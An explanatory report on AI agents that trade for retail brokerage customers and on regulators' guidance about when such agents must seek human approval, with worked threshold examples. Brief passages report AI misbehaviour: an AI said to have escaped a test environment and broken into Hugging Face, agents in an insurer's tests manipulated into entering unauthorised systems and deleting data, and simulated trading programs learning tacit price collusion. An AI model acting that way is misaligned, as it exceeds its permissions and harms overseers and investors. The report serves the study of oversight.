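| A strategy in advance | SoFi's Composer | The customer sets trading rules and can test them on past data first. |
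| Preset limits | Coinbase for Agents | The customer caps the money, the size of trades and the assets the agent may use. |
| Preset limits | Robinhood, outside agents | The money in the separate account is the limit. Some customers can also require approval. |
| Neither described | Webull, outside agents | The agent connects to the customer's main account, and the customer must check its orders. |

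With Composer, AI can help write a strategy's rules, but ordinary software follows them, so a customer who consents to the strategy can see in advance what will trigger a trade. An agent that chooses trades by reading the news is much harder to approve in advance, because the customer is approving its judgement about events that haven't happened yet.

At Robinhood, whether an outside AI agent asks the customer to approve a trade has mostly depended on the agent. In May, Robinhood said agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". According to its help pages, an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. By the autumn, Robinhood was adding an approval setting for accounts used by agents, but Finder reported that not all customers had it.

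An agent that asks for approval only because the customer told it to may misunderstand that instruction too. An approval setting at the broker can be much stronger if the broker's systems refuse any order the customer has not approved. The equivalent at a trading firm is a hard block, as opposed to asking a trader to be careful.

### One instruction, fifty orders

Robinhood's suggested instructions for customers to give an agent include one to buy $100 of a share "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Most people would probably take this to mean one purchase on any day when the share is down at least 2%. But an agent that checked the price every minute might buy another $100 each time it found the share still down.

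Suppose a customer has put $5,000 in the agent's account, and the share stays 2.5% down all afternoon. How much the agent spends depends on what else is in place:

| Safeguard | Agent spends |
|---|---|
| Separate account only | $5,000, after 50 minutes |
| $200 limit on each trade | $5,000, after 50 minutes |
| Customer sees a notification and disconnects the agent after 20 minutes | about $2,000 |
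| $300 limit on each day's trading | $300 |
| Approval of each order, with the customer refusing the second | $100 |

The limit on each trade doesn't help here, because every order is the right size but there are too many of them. Trading firms have the same problem when they limit child orders but not the parent order. The Market Access Rule's checks on orders going to an exchange might not help either, because the customer can afford every purchase and one order a minute is hardly suspicious.

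The customer still owns the shares, so the $5,000 is not lost. But if the share price falls another 10%, they lose $500, when they had expected to risk $10.

Order approval works best in this example, but it is also the control customers are most likely to switch off. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which would repeat a strategy around the clock, including "while you sleep", when customers can't approve orders. Loops had not launched by the end of October, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, so it is too early to know how customers will combine them with approvals.

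Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. A US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so a task that ran every minute and proposed a trade on one run in ten would require 39 approval decisions a day. Many people would soon approve trades as casually as Citi's trader dismissed pop-up warnings, or would turn off the approval requirement.

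For frequent trading, it would be better to ask customers for consent only when an order is unusual, such as a third purchase of the same share in one day. The customer in the example would then get only one request, for an order worth checking.

### Stopping an agent

Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect an agent with one tap. Its disclosures warn that agents' strategies may "move quickly" and may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A customer can disconnect an agent quickly but may not notice a problem for hours.

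Disconnecting an agent also does less than a trading firm's kill switch. Under the employee test terms, pausing the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders it had already sent to Robinhood. An order to buy at slightly below the market price, for example, could still trade later. The terms for customers may differ, but a customer who disconnects an agent to stop it should also check for open orders.

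### The customer as supervisor

Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for their agents' orders. The other four companies in Finder's comparison also leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. European rules require a trading firm to have someone other than the trader monitor its algorithms. The retail customer who instructs an agent is usually the only person watching it, and is no more likely to spot a flaw in the instructions later than when writing them.

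If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That could settle whether the agent disobeyed, but if the instruction was ambiguous, like the one above, the customer might have nothing to dispute.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects US brokerage customers, covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It would not cover an AI agent's mistakes, such as an unwanted purchase, at a broker that has not failed.

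The claim that Robinhood doesn't control the agents is reasonable for an outside agent that a customer has built or chosen, but less convincing for Robinhood Agents. Robinhood decides which models customers can use, provides the tools and market data, and runs the approval setting. The employee terms called the agent a "first-party experience" powered by another company's model. Yet at the end of October, Robinhood's page for the new product still carried the disclaimer about third-party agents.

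Robinhood also argues that hosting agents is not financial advice. According to Roberts, the company likens an agent's suggestions and actions to something a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison works fairly well for suggestions but less well for actions, because a friend can't usually place the customer's order. Roberts adds that it is unclear who would be legally liable if an agent went wrong.

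Coinbase Advisor is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and has a legal duty to act in its customers' interests. It is also the only product in Finder's comparison that always requires approval before acting. Coinbase still says that customers are fully responsible for their own trading.

### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents that trade for ordinary investors. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, accepted that agents could help people make faster, better-informed decisions, but said brokers' use of them raised "serious questions" about investor protection and brokers' responsibilities. Finder names seven signatories, while the law firm Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight.

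The lawmakers asked 13 questions in their letter. The most important for oversight was whether a broker still has its usual obligations when another company's AI places the trade. The lawmakers were concerned that brokers could avoid those obligations by calling agents third-party tools. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or influences investors' behaviour.

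Atkins had until 31 July to answer the letter. It had no legal force of its own, and its signatories belonged to the minority party in the House. Finder knew of no public reply by late August, and in November it still described the regulatory framework as unfinished.

In October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" on AI, because guidance might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). That puts the responsibility on advisers, but Robinhood says its agents don't give advice. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has told brokers to govern the risks of agents that act without human validation, but it wrote its rules before customers could bring their own agents.

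### How much people use them

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by late September. Later in the autumn, Robinhood reported about 200,000 accounts, less than 1% of its customer base. Agents had traded more than $1.6 billion in these accounts, an average of about $8,000 each. Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated that agents could carry out some 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year.

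Robinhood said in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times a day for each account. Looking up a price counts as using a tool, so Roberts was mistaken in reporting the figure as 30 million transactions. Most of the uses must have been something other than trades, because 30 million trades would have averaged only $53 each even if agents had done all $1.6 billion of their trading in a single day.

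There is little public evidence on how often the agents make mistakes. Three customers told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that they had suffered no major losses and that no agent had gone rogue. One said that an account at Public had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, helped by an options trade that returned over 500%. Such a gain is stronger evidence of the risk the agent took than of its reliability, and customers who lost money may be less willing to talk to a reporter.

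The best-known error happened outside the brokers. In February an OpenAI employee gave an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in crypto but sent everything it held, which it valued at about $250,000. A limit on the size of each payment would have prevented the transfer, and requiring a person to approve it probably would have too.

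Robinhood can compare customers' instructions with their agents' actions. It could improve the evidence by publishing how often the two differ and how many complaints concern trades that customers had approved.

### When many agents react at once

A mistake by one customer's agent mainly hurts that customer. The Bank of England's simulations concern the separate risk that many agents will respond to the same event in the same way and amplify a market swing.

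Agents may behave alike because many customers use the same few models, which draw on much of the same public information. The Wall Street Journal describes a working paper, distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which AI models were asked for a general investment strategy. The models tended to recommend a narrow set of shares with high valuations and a lot of media coverage, and they did not appear to beat simple benchmarks. Customers who give their agents specific strategies may get more varied results.

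Human investors also follow one another, and in 2007 some professional funds with similar models lost heavily when they tried to sell at the same time. Agents could make this worse by acting faster. Suppose 100,000 agents each decide to sell $1,000 of the same share after bad news. If they all act within a minute, they place $100 million of sell orders in that minute. If each has to wait for its owner to approve the sale, and the owners respond evenly over four hours, the average is about $420,000 a minute, and lower still because some owners will refuse.

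So order approval can protect the market as well as the customer, even if most people approve whatever their agents propose. But it also slows buying, and a shortage of buyers caused much of the damage in the 2010 flash crash. A market in which agents needed approval to buy but not to sell would be worse than one in which they needed it for every order or for none.

Agents at retail brokers probably still trade too little to move the whole market. Robinhood's agents took months to trade $1.6 billion, while Citi sold $1.4 billion of European shares in 14 minutes in 2022. The agents could affect prices sooner in a small company's shares, or if Moomoo's forecast proves right and other brokers reach similar levels.

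### Whether rivalry loosened approval

Five companies launched products in about three months, which looks like a race. Investors also rewarded speed. Robinhood's shares rose 2.5% when it presented its agents in September, and analysts praised how quickly it was releasing products, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). Morgan Stanley's analyst said agents were one of two key products the bank had been watching for. On its next earnings call, Robinhood said it had launched 17 new products, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

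But companies may launch similar products at the same time because the technology has just become good enough. The Information links Robinhood's May launch to the growing popularity of models such as Claude Opus, a trend every broker could see.

The later products do not require less consent than the earlier ones, so the order of launches does not suggest that each broker loosened approval to beat the last. Public, which launched first, requires customers to approve an agent once, before it goes live. SoFi's product, launched three months later, follows rules the customer has set. Robinhood Agents came last and requires approval of every order unless the customer changes the setting. Kraken, a crypto exchange that plans to put agents at the centre of its next app, says it will keep a human in the loop.

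Robinhood's default became stricter between May and September. The second product may have been stricter because it was for less technical customers, or because Robinhood had learned from the first. Either way, the change is evidence against the view that brokers are simply competing to remove approval.

The best evidence on the other side is that Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents before all customers had a setting to approve trades. It clearly knew how to offer one, because the same announcement introduced a credit card for agents that let customers require manual approval of every purchase. An agent buying trainers could therefore face a stricter check than one investing thousands of dollars. Months later, some customers with outside agents still had no approval setting for trades.

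This shows that Robinhood was willing to launch without the check, but not that it feared losing to a rival. It may have thought that technical customers could manage their own agents, and it called the product a beta, an early version still being tested. Robinhood did wait with the in-app agent. It warned employees in their terms that the approval setting was "still being built" and might not work, but the version it announced to the public had approval on from the start.

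Statements by Robinhood executives show more ambition than haste. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive, told CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent", according to Finder. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president, said investors are "at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood". Both men were promoting a product, and neither said the company had dropped a check to launch it sooner.

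A broker could also want to require fewer customer approvals even if it had no rivals. Morgan Stanley's analyst expects Robinhood's new products to bring "more activity/customer" and more revenue as a result. If an agent proposes 40 trades a month and its owner misses ten of the approval requests, the broker loses ten trades. Competition makes the problem worse only if the requests bother customers enough that they switch brokers.

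Some customers probably want agents that trade without asking them to approve each order. Traders told the Wall Street Journal that they liked agents because they did not have to watch a screen and their emotions could not interfere. Approving every order would remove much of that benefit. Robinhood also said that its official connection spared customers the "workarounds" they needed elsewhere. If customers are going to connect agents anyway, a separate account with notifications is safer than giving an agent the customer's password.

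Customer demand had a worse effect with naked access, where a trading firm wanted the check removed and its broker took on much of the risk. A Robinhood customer who turns off approval mainly risks their own deposit, so the case for letting them choose is stronger. That doesn't hold as well if they don't understand the choice, or if many agents sell at once and other investors bear some of the losses.

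Tenev's main argument for the agents is that they give ordinary people tools "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". That is a real benefit for someone who could never have written a trading program. But professionals usually use these tools with tested limits and colleagues who can object, and a small investor has no such colleagues. Public, SoFi and Coinbase Advisor suggest that brokers can widen access and still ask customers to consent to a strategy or an order. Nobody outside the brokers can yet see how many customers leave approval on when they are free to turn it off.

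## Guidance on when an AI agent must ask a person

A Robinhood customer can decide with one setting whether an AI agent has to ask before it trades. At a bank or fund manager, the firm makes that decision for its traders and may have to defend it to a regulator. On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, published its final guidance on the responsible use of AI. The FSB wants each firm to define in advance when an agent must stop and ask a person, but does not expect a person to approve everything the agent does.

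### What calls for closer oversight

The guidance consists of 12 practices, and the tenth is human oversight, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Greek trade site InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB ties the intensity of oversight to five things: materiality (roughly, how much a use of AI matters to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. On a trading desk they might look like this:

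| | Less oversight | More oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | The agent trades a small part of the desk's money. | It trades most of the money. |
| Risk | It buys shares that are easy to sell again. | It sells options that could lose far more than they earn. |
| Autonomy | It suggests orders, and a trader enters them. | It places orders itself. |
| Complexity | It follows one instruction using one source of data. | It combines many sources or passes work to other agents. |
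| Explainability | It gives reasons that a trader can check. | It gives a forecast without usable reasons. |

These five factors can conflict. An agent that buys $50 million of government bonds a day by a simple rule is material but easy to explain, while one that trades $1 million of options based on its reading of the news is less material but harder to explain. Firms have to weigh the factors for themselves.

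If a system is hard to explain, the FSB suggests choosing a more explainable one where feasible, or adding other controls to compensate. Having the agent ask for approval more often is one such control, but it gives only limited protection, because a trader who can't tell why the agent wants to sell a share can check the order's size and price but can't judge whether selling is a good idea.

### What changed between June and October

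In a draft published for comment in June, the FSB (2026) warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). For agents that carry out financial transactions, the FSB recommended that one or two people approve any transaction above a threshold value, as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* (2026) reports. It also recommended limiting agents' access to payment systems and recording every transaction.

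The final version puts more weight on risk. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger could be an amount of money, an unfamiliar security or a sudden fall in prices. The FSB said it strengthened this part because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. Policymakers also became more worried after several incidents, including one in July in which AI from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

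The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their human resources controls to them. The comparison had some practical use, because a new trader gets a login, limited access to systems, a position limit and a manager, and an agent needs an equivalent of each. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls on agents might resemble those on employees, such as records of who started, approved or supervised each agent. But it wanted firms to focus on those capabilities and stop describing agents as employees.

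The final guidance warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is a good reason to write down when an agent must ask a person. A trader told to cut the firm's holdings of bank shares by Friday would probably phone a manager before selling them at any price on Friday afternoon, even if no rule required it. A firm can't count on an agent to ask first.

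The FSB adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A threshold that suits an agent trading only shares may be far too high once the agent can also trade options. The firm should review its thresholds whenever it changes the agent, much as Two Sigma needed new approval whenever someone changed a model's parameters.

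The trigger for asking a person must also be outside the agent's control. DIGIT describes an FSB case study of a large life insurer, whose tests showed that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One tried to delete data files. A manipulated agent might also ignore an instruction to ask for approval, so the firm's order system should hold the order until a person approves it.

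### An agent that proposes 200 orders a day

In an invented example, a trading desk's agent proposes these orders on a typical day:

| Size of each order | Number of orders | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 100 | $3 million |
| $100,000 | 60 | $6 million |
| $500,000 | 30 | $15 million |
| $2 million | 8 | $16 million |
| $10 million | 2 | $20 million |
| All orders | 200 | $60 million |

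If a trader needs three minutes to check an order properly, the firm's choice of threshold has these effects:

| Orders that need approval | Number to review | Time needed | Value that passes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 10 hours | none |
| Above $50,000 | 100 | 5 hours | $3 million (5%) |
| Above $250,000 | 40 | 2 hours | $9 million (15%) |
| Above $1 million | 10 | 30 minutes | $24 million (40%) |
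| Above $5 million | 2 | 6 minutes | $40 million (67%) |

One person could not check every order within the six and a half hours of a US trading day. The $50,000 threshold halves the work and leaves only 5% of the value unreviewed. Raising the threshold from $250,000 to $1 million saves another hour and a half but leaves a further $15 million unreviewed.

A size threshold alone misses small orders that are unusually risky. Suppose the firm picks the $1 million threshold and adds two risk triggers, one for any security the agent has not traded before and one for any order above 5% of a share's daily volume. These triggers catch 12 orders a day. Four are already above $1 million, and the other eight total $1.25 million. The trader now has 18 orders to review, which takes 54 minutes, and $22.75 million still passes unreviewed. The eight extra orders are the ones most likely to be wrong or hard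 to undo, though they add little to the total value reviewed.

Reviewing fewer orders can even catch as many mistakes. Suppose two of the 200 orders are mistakes, and on average one of them is among the 18. A trader who reads the 18 carefully and catches 80% of the mistakes in them stops 0.8 mistakes a day. A trader who hurries through all 200 and catches 40% also stops 0.8. The triggers do better whenever

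share of mistakes that the triggers select × catch rate for selected orders > catch rate for all orders

Citi's 711 warnings and the research on doctors suggest that people reviewing a long queue can miss many of the errors in it. A firm could measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue and blocking those orders from reaching the market.

An approval threshold for individual orders does not limit the total value a faulty agent can trade. On a normal day, orders under the $1 million threshold total $24 million, but an agent stuck in a loop could send 1,000 orders of $900,000 each, or $900 million in total, without asking anyone. The firm therefore also needs a hard daily limit on the total value the agent may trade without approval, perhaps $30 million.

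A similar limit on total purchases of each company's shares would stop the agent from avoiding approval by splitting its orders. If it buys $2 million of one company's shares in ten orders of $200,000, no order reaches the $1 million threshold. If the firm requires approval once unapproved purchases of those shares would reach $1 million in total, the agent has to ask before the fifth order.

Ramasamy (2026), who responded to the FSB's draft as an individual, proposed fixing in advance the points in a process where human review is "operationally feasible and genuinely effective". For most large trades, that point comes before an execution algorithm splits the parent order, because nobody can usefully review the child orders. The approval should also expire, so that the trader sees the new price and decides again. If the agent proposes buying $2 million of a share at $50 and the trader consents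 half an hour later, when the price is $51, the firm pays $40,000 more for the same shares.

### Voluntary practices and the wish to move fast

The FSB's practices are voluntary. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of FSB slides for a public event in July, presents them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. A firm therefore does not break the law just by ignoring them, but an agent's orders must still comply with existing rules such as RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule.

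Voluntary guidance can still influence regulators. The law firm Skadden, writing about the draft in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the guidance to affect how regulators supervise firms. That prospect worried the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body, which asked that nobody turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). Its concern is reasonable for thresholds, because a $1 million order is large for one desk and trivial for another.

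Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had the opposite worry. It argued that firms with "a commercial incentive to move fast" could use a non-binding menu to justify whatever they were already doing.

In the example, the desk could have a financial incentive to raise the size threshold. Suppose waiting for approval costs it an average of 0.02% of an order's value because prices move in the meantime. If raising the threshold from $1 million to $5 million means that $16 million of orders a day no longer have to wait, the desk saves $3,200 a day, or $800,000 over 250 trading days. It would see this saving every month, while a mistake that the lower threshold would have caught might not happen for years. A regulator could at least require the firm to keep to the thresholds it had chosen and explain any increase.

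PYMNTS reports that the FSB also counts reduced competitiveness among the risks of not adopting AI. That is fair, but a manager in a hurry could cite it to justify less oversight.

### What other regulators expect

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. They contain 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA found that firms using AI safely generally had clearly defined human oversight and triggers for passing a problem to someone more senior.

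*AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that other firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that staff had no clear route for raising problems or challenging a decision. Competitive pressure might explain this, but so might carelessness. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. In the example, a trader who approves all 200 orders in ten minutes would comply with a rule that a person must approve every order, but the oversight would not be meaningful.

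The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, and that some had not adapted their monitoring as their AI systems changed. The FCA wants assurance for agents to be continuous, which fits the FSB's warning about new tools and prompts.

In late November the FCA also addressed the companies that supply agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Technology companies could come under financial regulation as their products become able to make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). That would make it harder for the companies involved to leave responsibility with the customer, as several retail brokers do in their terms.

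Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, wants controls to match an AI agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not think a person should have to approve every output or action, as HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026) reports.

### How far professional desks have gone

Most financial firms already use agents, but very few let them trade. Only 2% of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey had given any agents broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades or making payments. The survey had about 105 firms, so the 2% is probably two firms. It covers financial services in general, so some of the firms may have no trading desk.

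The SFC's survey in July and August covered 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed Hong Kong companies. Among respondents, 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, mostly for finding information, drafting, programming and office work. Some also used them in activities related to trading. The two surveys covered different firms and may have defined agents differently, so the gap between Hong Kong's 30% and Britain's 80% doesn't prove that Hong Kong is behind.

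JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from November. This probably means that a person or an approved model decides what to buy or sell, and software works out how to carry out the trade. People at these firms can hardly approve every order, since nearly all professional trading uses algorithms.

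One reason for caution may be that firms don't fully understand the AI they buy. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A trader at one of these firms could check an agent's order against the market, but might have no colleague who could explain the model behind it.

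### What approving single orders can't catch

凤凰网 also describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School, a US business school, in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs did not communicate, but by repeatedly responding to one another's trades, they could gradually come to manipulate prices.

In an invented example of how this might happen, two programs each offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earn the gap. Whenever one narrows its gap from 4 cents to 3 to win more business, the other does the same, and both earn less. After enough attempts, both programs learn, without any agreement, to leave the gap at 4 cents. Real competition would have reduced it to 1, so investors pay 3 cents a share too much.

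A person approving these quotes would see nothing wrong, because a 4-cent gap looks normal if every quote has one. To notice the problem, someone has to compare many days of trading across firms, which an exchange or regulator can do much better than a trading desk. A simulation can show that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets, where new firms can enter and undercut the others.

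Approving orders one at a time also does little to prevent many agents from making the same trade for the same reason. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers account for 54% of the arrangements through which firms connect to AI models. Ten traders at ten firms might each approve a sensible sale without knowing that the other nine were doing the same.

### Whether approval should last as agents improve

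The value of approval falls as an agent gets better. Suppose a trader reviewing all 200 orders catches half of the agent's mistakes but also wrongly refuses 2% of its good orders:

| Agent's mistakes | Mistakes stopped per day | Good orders refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order in 100 | 1 | about 4 |
| 1 order in 1,000 | 0.1 | about 4 |

With the first agent, the review is worthwhile if a mistake costs at least four times as much as a wrongly refused order, leaving aside the trader's pay. With the second, it must cost at least 40 times as much. Few $30,000 orders would meet that standard, but a $10 million order might, as might a basket like Citi's, which lost $48 million. Better agents are therefore a good reason to raise the thresholds, but a weaker reason to abolish them.

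Those who expect approval to fade can cite the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review forecasts that by 2030 people will move from doing tasks themselves towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results. The review covers retail finance, but trading desks made the same shift when algorithms took over child orders.

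*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that agents under some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The main risk it identifies is that agents able to write and run their own code beyond set constraints could override human control. This is a strong reason not to let a trading agent rewrite its own limits, but a much weaker reason to have a person approve every $30,000 order from an agent that can only propose trades.

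AI could also check the agent. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Such a checker could read all 200 orders without getting tired. But if it uses the same model as the agent, it may misread the same news story the same way, so it should at least use a different model and separate data.

People who stop making trading decisions may also lose the ability to judge them, and the FSB lists the loss of workers' skills among AI's risks. Clicking "approve" probably does little to preserve those skills. A firm that wants its traders to be able to take over in a crisis would do better to have them trade by hand regularly.

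Firms also need a lot of evidence before they can safely drop approval. If an agent makes no serious mistake in *n* independent orders, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of serious mistakes, with 95% confidence, at about

3 ÷ *n*

After 25 days at 200 orders a day, *n* is 5,000, and the agent could still be making a serious mistake about once every eight trading days. To show that it makes no more than one a year, the firm would need 150,000 orders without a serious mistake, which would take three years. Few firms will use the same model for that long, and three calm years would be little evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash.

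Firms could learn faster by sharing their records. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A bad order that a trader refused could be a useful near miss to report. If 30 firms used the same agent in the same way, they would together reach 150,000 orders in 25 days. In practice, firms would give the agent different tools and instructions, so each would still need some evidence of its own.
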